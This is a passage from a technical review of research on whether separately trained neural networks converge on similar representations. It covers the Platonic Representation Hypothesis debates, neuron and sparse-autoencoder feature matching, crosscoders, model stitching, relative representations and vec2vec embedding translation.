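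They regard this as a weakness of the score. If a caption has twelve images, the nearest neighbours of one image will often be the other eleven, while the nearest neighbours of the caption are captions for other scenes. The score can fall for this reason even if the models represent the scenes in the same way. The result weakens the original evidence but doesn't show that the models represent the scenes differently.

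In a separate experiment, Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models disagree simply because captions leave out visual detail. Huh and colleagues had already found that longer captions bring language models closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes such as dog breeds and vehicles. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between different vision models when measured with RSA, which compares the order of all the distances, and 83 to 92% when measured with CKA.

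The two scores differ because CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, RSA between vision and language models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest.

They conclude that the models represent coarse categories similarly but organise finer detail differently. The ImageNet results support this less clearly than the experiments with larger collections. RSA between vision and language models was 0.79 for the average representations of whole classes, about 84% of the lowest value between vision models. For the ordering of images within a class, the vision-language value was 77 to 85% of the value between vision models. By this measure, vision and language models were about as close on fine structure as on coarse structure.

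Finding only coarse agreement would also be weaker evidence against the NAH than against the strict form of the PRH, because everyday concepts such as "dog" and "car" are coarse categories. The NAH doesn't require a vision model and a language model to agree on which of a thousand dogs are most alike.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local neighbours with global geometry. You and colleagues tested this contrast with their spanning-tree score, which covers the whole collection but, like the neighbour score, ignores exact distances.

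They used the same 204 pairs and calibration as Gröger and colleagues and found above-chance tree overlap in every pair. The overlap rose with model size, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. They concluded that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

The near-perfect correlation may arise simply because the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of 136 pairs of vision and language models, such links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. The remaining links connect separate clusters, so they are better evidence of global structure. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of these links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish whether this agreement grows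 with model size.

You and colleagues also tested what happens when a shared neighbour or link counts fully only if its length is similar in both models. Under a loose requirement, the neighbour score kept 86% of its original value and the tree score 83%. Under a stricter one, they kept 39% and 35%, and under a very strict one, only about 6% each. The last figures are so low partly because the very strict rule removes more than 99% of a link's value for a 5% difference in length. The trend is more informative: the rise with model capability also weakened as the requirement tightened. The same happened with video and text.

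Both groups therefore find that models agree more on which inputs are related than on the exact distances between them. This fits the possibility that networks share features but weight them differently.

### When calibration hides a trend

Gröger and colleagues' calibration protects against false signs of convergence, but Shi and colleagues argue that it can also hide real ones. This can happen because the layers that match best may not be the ones that score highest by chance.

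Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.05, while another pair has a CKA of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.30. The highest real score is 0.40, from the first pair, but the threshold is about 0.30 because the second pair scores highest after shuffling. Calibration turns 0.40 into 0.14. If, in a larger model, the first pair's CKA rises to 0.45 and the second pair's chance level rises to 0.38, the calibrated score falls to 0.11. It falls even though the best match improved and its chance level stayed the same.

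Shi and colleagues proved that the average CKA after shuffling depends on each layer's effective dimension, which measures how evenly its variance is spread over directions. They could therefore predict the threshold from each model separately. They then measured how CKA changed with size in four families of language models, averaging over 17 vision models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that CKA always rises with size and −1 that it always falls.

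| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA. In Pythia, the fourth family, CKA grew faster than the highest chance level, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the calibrated and raw trends had the same direction in all four families. The trend also remained with a version of CKA whose average chance level is zero.

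This is a serious objection to treating the flattened trend as evidence against global convergence, but it doesn't establish that global convergence is happening. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons have only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but this method also reversed it.

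### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models could share neighbours but not distances. They propose that every model represents an object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes, plus some noise. The attributes are the same for all models, but the directions and weights differ.

A beach at sunset and a harbour at sunset share the attributes "sea" and "dusk", and neither shares anything with a kitchen. One model might give more weight to "sea" and another to "dusk". Both would place the beach closer to the harbour than to the kitchen, but they could disagree about how much closer. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that objects that share enough attributes must have similar representations if the noise and the overlap between attribute directions are small.

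To test the idea, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations from vision, language and combined models. If the shared part consists of attributes, the extracted features should match across models better than the original activations do. Neighbour overlap usually increased, especially between vision and language models, although it fell slightly for some pairs of the same type. The researchers discarded features active on more than 10% of inputs, so some of the improvement may come from removing common features that carry little information.

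Other results fit their account of bias and noise. Subtracting each model's average representation increased overlap for every pair. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, roughly as expected if errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples. This pattern held when the comparison included only words of the same grammatical type.

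This explanation for the PRH is the closest to the NAH because it involves a shared list of attributes instead of a table of distances. But the experiments did not test whether the attributes correspond to human concepts, and the largest model had about 4 billion parameters.

### Models that predict what happens next

Most tests of the PRH use still images and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, such as pushing a block or moving through a maze. Each network received its view of the scene from one of several fixed vision models, and all learned the same prediction task.

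Li and colleagues compared the internal layers of these predictors with those of a reference predictor built on a small DINOv2 model. As training went on, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE, two transformer vision models with quite different training objectives, generally became more similar to the reference. The predictor built on ResNet, an older type of vision network, remained dissimilar.

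Early in training, the similarity was usually lower in the predictor's layers than in the vision model's output, but it often recovered as the predictor learned, so it did not simply come from the vision models. Li and colleagues also used small trained connectors to join the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. The joined models succeeded 72 to 90% of the time in one maze task and 0 to 64% of the time in a harder task with a wall.

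These results support the idea that a shared prediction task can make networks more alike, but they don't show that capability is the cause. In the maze task, the reference and the predictor built on SigLIP both succeeded every time, while predictors built on larger DINOv2 models succeeded only 72 to 74% of the time. Yet these DINOv2 predictors were more similar to the reference than the SigLIP predictor was. Similarity therefore seemed to depend more on whether the vision models belonged to the same family than on success. It also did not rise steadily with longer training. All five tasks were simulations.

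### What is agreed and what is still in dispute

The researchers agree that separately trained image and text models share far more neighbours than chance would produce. They also agree that this overlap grows with capability in the model families Huh and colleagues tested, when measured with the original procedure on about 1,000 examples. None of them has found that exact distances match closely between the models.

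Even the growth in neighbour overlap depends on how the representations are preprocessed. When Shi and colleagues scaled them to the same length without first cutting off extreme activations, the trend with model size at the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

One dispute is whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones stronger than any in the original study. When they measured capability with tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models did not follow the original trend line, and their similarity to DINOv2 seemed to level off. The line predicted their similarity scores less accurately than guessing the average would have. It did somewhat better with two capability measures closer to ordinary text prediction. However,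 this test varied only the language models, and a fixed vision model may limit how high the similarity can go. They repeated the test with four sizes of DINOv2 and found the same levelling off, but left improving the language and vision models together to future work.

Researchers also disagree about whether models are converging on global structure. Gröger et al. find little evidence of convergence after calibration, You et al. find it in spanning trees, and Shi et al. consider the question open. Comparing layers chosen in advance, using a score whose chance level doesn't depend on width, would avoid the main objections to the existing tests. Including newer models would also help, since Gröger et al. and You et al. both used language models from 2023 or earlier.

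The camps also disagree about how similar representations must be to count as converging. Koepke and colleagues think full convergence would have to include fine detail, whereas Gröger and colleagues consider shared neighbourhoods a weaker form of convergence. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but argues that the reference to Plato doesn't follow from mathematics that only compares relations between inputs. The original paper had already conceded part of Koepke and colleagues' case. It said that differences in information between images and text would limit agreement, but left open whether that limit would matter in practice.

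## Matching individual neurons and features across networks

In the earlier gear example, CKA gives two networks a perfect score even though one has units for speed and temperature and the other has only blends of them. Matching single units is a stricter test than CKA. If speed and temperature vary independently, no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. If the second network spread speed evenly over 100 independent units, the highest correlation would be 0.1.

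Matching units is therefore a more direct test of claim 1b than comparing geometry. Yao and Feucht (2024) describe the same contrast between research on matching neurons and the Platonic hypothesis in *Universality*. But the test can be too strict, because a network may represent a feature as a direction that does not line up with any unit.

### Pairing units by correlation

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and reached almost identical accuracy. They ran the same images through all four and calculated the correlation between each unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another. Correlation suits this comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations.

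They then paired the units in two ways. In the first, they gave each unit its best match, even if several units shared a partner. In the second, they gave every unit a different partner, using an algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total correlation.

With free choice of partners, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst, so some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had none. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. Mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, gave similar results.

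Some units had a good match only when more than one unit could be matched to the same unit in the other network. Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching would pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. They also found that groups of units in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace of activation space, but the individual units corresponded to different directions within it. *Natural Abstractions* lists the unmatched units as evidence against strong versions of universality, but a unit without a counterpart may still correspond to a combination of units in the other network.

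### Universal neurons in language models

In 2020, Chris Olah and other researchers studying small circuits inside vision networks speculated that features and circuits are universal across models. If this is largely true, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of circuits and look up the parts of each new model in it.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on single neurons under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

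The best of many thousands of correlations can be fairly high by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other models, which mixes its neurons together. The excess correlation is the average best correlation with real neurons minus the average best correlation with rotated ones.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) exceeded it. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, although those two models have the same number of neurons.

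The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Many responded to one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded most strongly to that letter. Others tracked position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada. Some universal neurons had several near-duplicates within one model, which makes one-to-one pairing harder.

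These neurons also seem to matter more than one would expect from their small number. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training and mostly remain universal. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions considerably, whereas doing the same to other neurons had little effect.

### Rosetta neurons across architectures and sizes

The GPT-2 models shared an architecture and training data. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared much more varied vision models, including classifiers, networks trained without labels, a network trained with captions, and image generators. A pair of neurons counted as a match only if each was among the other's five closest by correlation. Each set of models and images typically yielded around 50 shared concepts. These included heads, hands and fish, but also contours and shading, so the method found some things that people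 wouldn't think to label.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended this to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They required each neuron to be the other's single best match. In a controlled test, they compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed:

| Model size (parameters) | Neurons per model | Matches after training | Matches before training |
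|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 (16.8%) | 51 (1.7%) |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 (12.5%) | 143 (1.2%) |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 (8.6%) | 97 (0.3%) |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 (5.3%) | 106 (0.1%) |

Larger models had more matches, but the matches made up a smaller share of their neurons. The number of matches grew roughly as *N*^0.68, where *N* is the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons gave about 4.8 times as many matches. For pairs of models from different families, the exponent was between about 0.5 and 0.7.

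The share of neurons that counts as matching depends heavily on the criterion. For Pythia-160M, it was 8.6% here but 1.3% in Gurnee and colleagues' study, because two neurons can be each other's best match without being strongly correlated. More training didn't always produce more matches. The 410-million-parameter models had 9,770 matches after 1,000 training steps, almost twice as many as at the end of training.

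Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by supposing that networks have more useful features than neurons. They rank the features by importance, with the *r*th having importance *r*^(−β) for some β > 1. Let *s*ᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature *r*. The network then chooses the values of *s*ᵣ to maximise

Σᵣ *r*^(−β) log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σᵣ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. At the optimum, an extra unit of isolation is equally valuable for every feature that gets any, which gives *s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 up to some cut-off rank *r*₀, and zero beyond it. Putting this into the budget shows that *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). If neurons match across networks only when they isolate a feature cleanly enough, the number of matches grows at the same rate. The observed exponents correspond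 to β between about 1.4 and 2.

The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest continue to mix many features. The measurements agreed with this, although they rely on imperfect proxies for selectivity. One matched neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter network picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 (the score penalises both missed and wrongly selected examples). An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

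If this account is right, the low fraction of matching neurons is a poor measure of how many features two networks share. Both may represent the same less important features but mix them differently across their neurons. Testing this requires a way to separate the features.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

When a network represents more features than it has neurons, researchers call this superposition. It can work if only a few features are active at once, since the network can give each feature its own direction without much interference. As a result, single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

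A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It turns a network's activations *h* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction. The function σ prevents negative strengths and sets most strengths to zero. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the SAE might rebuild the activations as 3 times a "dog" direction plus 2 times a "beach" direction.

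Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The original design keeps the number of active features small by adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths. A newer design, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token.

Researchers expected SAE features to be more comparable across networks than neurons are, because each feature is a direction in activation space that need not line up with any single neuron. Two networks could mix "dog" and "beach" differently across their neurons, yet an SAE trained on each network might still recover both features.

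*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoder features have similar relations to one another in different language models. For example, if the features for "January" and "March" are close in one model, their counterparts should be close in another. The researchers paired features across models whose activations correlated most strongly on the same text, then compared how the paired features' directions were arranged in each model.

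For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. RSA, a stricter measure, gave only 0.195, but random pairing gave about 0.0004. Groups of features about one subject also tended to match. In two small Pythia models, 24 features about emotions scored 0.83 by SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for random pairings.

These scores cover only a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, kept only pairs with a strongly activating word in common, and dropped cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The models in each main comparison also came from the same developer and used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The results are good evidence that features responding to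 the same words have similar relations in related models, but they don't show that most features have counterparts.

### Two autoencoders, one network

SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

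Each SAE feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for rebuilding them. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one-to-one using each kind of direction separately. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. 42% of features met this standard. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% did. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

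The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many still had clear meanings. For instance, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to short groups of letters inside words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, but not a complete list of the features the network really uses.

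If two SAEs trained on the same network share only 42% of their features, a 42% overlap between SAEs trained on different networks would not show that the networks differ. Researchers need to know how much SAEs trained on the same network differ before they can attribute differences in features to the networks.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured that agreement more closely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only the directions the SAEs use to reconstruct activations.

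They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
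| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The network was the same in every row, so these differences come from the SAEs. The most stable SAE in the table also explained the least variance, so high stability doesn't make an SAE the best one. Longer training didn't eliminate instability, as about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

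Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, whereas those of stable features more often mentioned phrases. Stability also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one. Few features were stable on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although many could still be described convincingly.

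The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time because different runs divided the plane along different directions.

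Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found much the same thing in neurons. The result resembles the prediction from condensation that a feature in one network may correspond to a small group of features in another. It doesn't settle claim 1b. The artificial data contained 20 discrete features in the plane, so an SAE can fail to find a discrete set that exists. In other cases there may be no separate features to find. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B all arrange the months in a circle. Two SAEs could divide that circle into different features, and the shared abstraction would then be the circle.

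### Dictionaries trained on several models

Training a single dictionary on several models at once avoids the need to match separate dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a version for vision models that learns to reconstruct the activations of all the other models from those of any one. *SPARC* (2025) extends the approach to combinations of image and text models, and reports a concept-alignment score of 0.80 out of 1 on a large collection of photographs. Training pushes the dictionary towards features that work across models, so such scores are not independent evidence of convergence.

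A crosscoder can represent differences as well. It combines the activations of models A and B for the same text into one list *z* of feature strengths, but each model has its own set of directions for rebuilding its activations. If feature *i* has the directions **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ in the two models, researchers calculate

*R*ᵢ = ‖**a**ᵢ‖ / (‖**a**ᵢ‖ + ‖**b**ᵢ‖).

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, a value near 1 suggests one specific to A, and a value near 0 suggests one specific to B. If one model has much wider layers, the lengths need correcting first. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this by dividing each length by the square root of the layer's width.

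The method can exaggerate differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) warns that an L1 penalty causes "shrinkage and latent decoupling". Shrinkage can reduce a feature's direction in one model almost to zero even when the concept is present in that model. In decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features in the two models. Recent crosscoders therefore often use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features without an L1 penalty.

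Crosscoders can also hide differences between models. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models while taking up only one of the limited number of features that can be active at once, so training favours it over a feature that helps only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed on artificial data that crosscoders learn model-specific concepts later than shared ones. They then reserved some features for each model that the other could not use. This recovered more of the model-specific concepts, but usually mislabelled more shared ones as specific.

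They applied this design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The reserved features included one in Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and one in Llama that controlled claims of American superiority. These results show that crosscoders can find meaningful differences between models, but they do not measure how much the two models share, because the researchers fixed the proportion of reserved features at 5% in advance.

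An ordinary crosscoder doesn't fix the proportion of shared features, but the count still depends on the cut-offs researchers choose. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. With cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, it counted 18,940 shared features and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. But the values did not fall into three clear groups, so other cut-offs would have been just as defensible. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many features that look model-specific by this measure, or that occupy reserved places, correspond to shared concepts.

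Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked features without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature's direction, and had an AI judge compare how the original and transferred directions changed the two models' answers. Reserved features failed to transfer more often than the most model-specific features of an ordinary crosscoder. A failed transfer could still mean that the linear map was too simple, so repeating the training with many seeds to see which differences reappear would also help.

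## Translating and swapping representations between networks

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked their features by moving a direction from one model into another and comparing its effects. Researchers can test whole representations in a similar way. If two networks have learned the same abstractions, a simple map should turn one network's activations into activations the other can use. The theorem on natural latents guarantees at most that some translation exists, so it matters how simple the map is and what information the researcher needed to find it.

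### Joining half of one network to half of another

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Cut two trained networks in the middle. Keep the early layers of network A (the sender) and the late layers of network B (the receiver), and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a connector that turns A's activations *h* into a list of the length B expects. It is usually *Mh* + *c*, where *M* is a table of weights and *c* a list of offsets.
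3. Train only *M* and *c*, usually so that the joined network gives the right labels.
4. Measure the joined network's error on new inputs. The stitching penalty is this error minus B's own error.

The connector has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task from almost any input, making the penalty low regardless of what A had learned. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially in late layers, so their connector could not learn the task on its own. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using untrained senders to measure how much of the task the connector learns.

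Joining two networks added little error when the one supplying the early layers had been trained. Joining image classifiers that differed only in their random seed added at most about three percentage points, whichever layer they were joined at. Replacing the early layers of an ordinary classifier with those of a network trained without labels added up to five points. In one such comparison, CKA similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the added error never exceeded three points.

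The two measures can disagree because stitching ignores any information the receiving network doesn't use. If we add 1,000 units that output random noise to A's layer, CKA falls, but the connector can give those units zero weight. The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Bansal and colleagues improved a network trained on 10,000 images by replacing its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000. This fits the idea that better networks learn better versions of the same features, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike.

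### When the two halves encode different things

Later results suggested that low penalties were weaker evidence of similar representations than they had seemed. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of one network could feed into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the connector was finding activations that produced the right answers but differed from those the receiver normally gets.

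Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching as a similarity measure by stitching networks to themselves. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself, but stitching did so only 64% of the time for a convolutional network and 24% of the time for a vision transformer. They trained detectors to recognise unusual activations and concluded that the connector often passes activations to the receiving network that are unlike those produced by real images, a problem that can also arise when swapping a concept's value.

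The strongest objection is that stitching can succeed even when the two halves encode entirely different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to name the colours of plain patches. They showed the patches to the colour network and passed its activations to the digit network through a connector, which they trained so that each colour produced the output for a particular digit. The joined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits.

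The same thing happened with more realistic networks. When a network trained on photographs was joined to the last layer of a birdsong classifier, the combination sorted ten classes of photographs with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong classifier's 78.0% on its own task. Clusters of random numbers, used in place of a sending network, reached 100% accuracy when fed into the late layers of a photograph classifier.

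Smith and colleagues think this works because the sender's classes are already well separated. Suppose each of ten classes forms a tight cluster in a layer with at least nine units. A connector of the form *Mh* + *c* can then send the ten cluster centres to any ten points, including the receiver's own cluster centres in any order, unless the sender's centres are arranged in a special way, such as all lying on one line. The labels determine the order. In another experiment, a digit network joined to itself learned to label every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on, particularly when the join was in a later layer.

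The problem also arises in ordinary stitching, which is less extreme than these experiments because both networks have learned the same task. When each digit had its own background colour, a network that relied on colour could be stitched into one that relied on shape, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. A low penalty therefore shows that both networks separate the same classes, but they may use different properties to do it.

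A large drop in accuracy after stitching is also hard to interpret. A network trained to rely on shape reached only 49% accuracy when stitched into an ordinary photograph classifier whose own accuracy was 76%. The two networks may have encoded different things, the shape-trained network may have separated its classes poorly, or training may have failed to find a good connector between them.

### Connectors trained without labels

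One remedy is direct matching, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also used. The researcher shows both networks the same images and trains the connector to make *Mh* + *c* match B's activations as closely as possible. This stops the connector from using the labels to rearrange the classes. Balogh and Jelasity tested direct matching and always found a layer most similar to itself. Using the joined network's accuracy, they also identified the corresponding layer of another convolutional network 66% of the time, compared with 35% when they trained the connector on labels.

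Like CKA, direct matching can't separate two properties that always occur together. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) confirmed this with photographs in which the colours of a few added pixels revealed the class. The deep layers of networks that relied on these pixels looked similar to those of ordinary networks, even with direct matching.

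Their solution starts with random noise and adjusts it until the activations of A, the sender, are nearly the same as for a real photograph. B, the receiver, may still respond differently to the two images. They train the connector to reproduce B's response to the adjusted noise, then test it on real photographs. If A relies only on the coloured pixels, the adjusted noise needs to contain only those pixels. B then recognises no object in it, so the connector learns a translation that fails on real photographs.

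With this method, agreement between the pixel-reliant network and the ordinary one fell to chance. It fell less between networks that differed only in their seed, but ordinary networks still look less similar than they did before. These results answer Smith and colleagues' objection fairly well for image classifiers, the only networks in the study. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check the result against.

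### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid training a connector at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of inputs as anchors and describe every other input by the cosine of the angle between its representation and each anchor's. An input with activations **x** and anchors with activations **a**₁, …, **a**ₖ becomes the list

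(cos(**x**, **a**₁), …, cos(**x**, **a**ₖ)).

For example, suppose networks A, B and C each represent the same two anchors and a new input. B's arrangement of these three points is A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. C's arrangement is A's with only the first coordinate of each point doubled.

| Network | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | New input | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
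| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| B | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−8, 6) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| C | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (6, 4) | (0.83, 0.55) |

The coordinates in A and B look unrelated, but the relative representations are identical. A network's late layers, if trained on relative representations from A, can therefore accept those from B without further training. They would get different inputs from C, even though a linear connector could undo the stretching. Success with relative representations is therefore evidence that the angles between representations match across the two networks, which is more than stitching requires.

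Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of word representations, FastText and Word2Vec, which were trained on different data. They used 300 words as anchors and tested about 20,000. Between the two sets, a word's original representations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01, while its relative representations had 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word. The two sets agreed less on a word's ten nearest neighbours, with shared neighbours making up 34 to 39% of all the words in either list.

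They also trained about 2,000 networks to classify the items in a citation network, varying the seed, depth, training method and other settings. Networks whose relative representations were closer to those of a good reference network tended to be more accurate. This resembles the Platonic hypothesis, but the experiment covered only one small task.

The anchors must correspond across the networks. For two languages, they can be translations of the same reviews. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis that develops the method, states that this correspondence makes the alignment possible. Properties that always occur together are a problem, as they are for direct matching.

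### Translation without paired examples

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have embeddings at small angles to each other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between the embeddings of two such models without seeing any passage embedded by both.

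Learning to translate between two models' embeddings without matched examples is possible only if the two sets of embeddings have similar shapes. If passages about football form a large cluster close to athletics and far from tax law in both models, that pattern helps to match the clusters. Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with the same objective and type of data become similar enough for someone to learn such a translation. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

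They gave vec2vec a million embeddings from each model, all of different passages. Small networks convert the embeddings into a shared space and then into either model's format. Training imposes several requirements:

- Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own format should return almost unchanged.
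- So should one that goes to the other model's format and back.
- The similarities between passages should survive translation.

A map could produce realistic-looking output and still be wrong, for example by turning every football passage into a plausible embedding of a tax passage. The map is therefore also required to recover the original embedding when translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings. For one pair of models, removing either requirement reduced the accuracy from 91% to zero.

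Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec's translations by searching for the correct match among 8,192 embeddings. Across 20 combinations of source and target model, they found it 82 to 100% of the time. Six of these combinations provide no evidence for the method, because the untranslated embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time. The three models in those six were all built on BERT and probably inherited their coordinates from it. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, and vec2vec's success rate was still in the same range.

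The translations were less reliable outside the training material, which came from questions and Wikipedia answers:

| Test | Correct match found first | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia text | 82–100% | 8,192 |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 800 |
| Medical records, between models not both built on BERT | 1–60% | 8,192 |
| To or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 0–72% | 8,192 |

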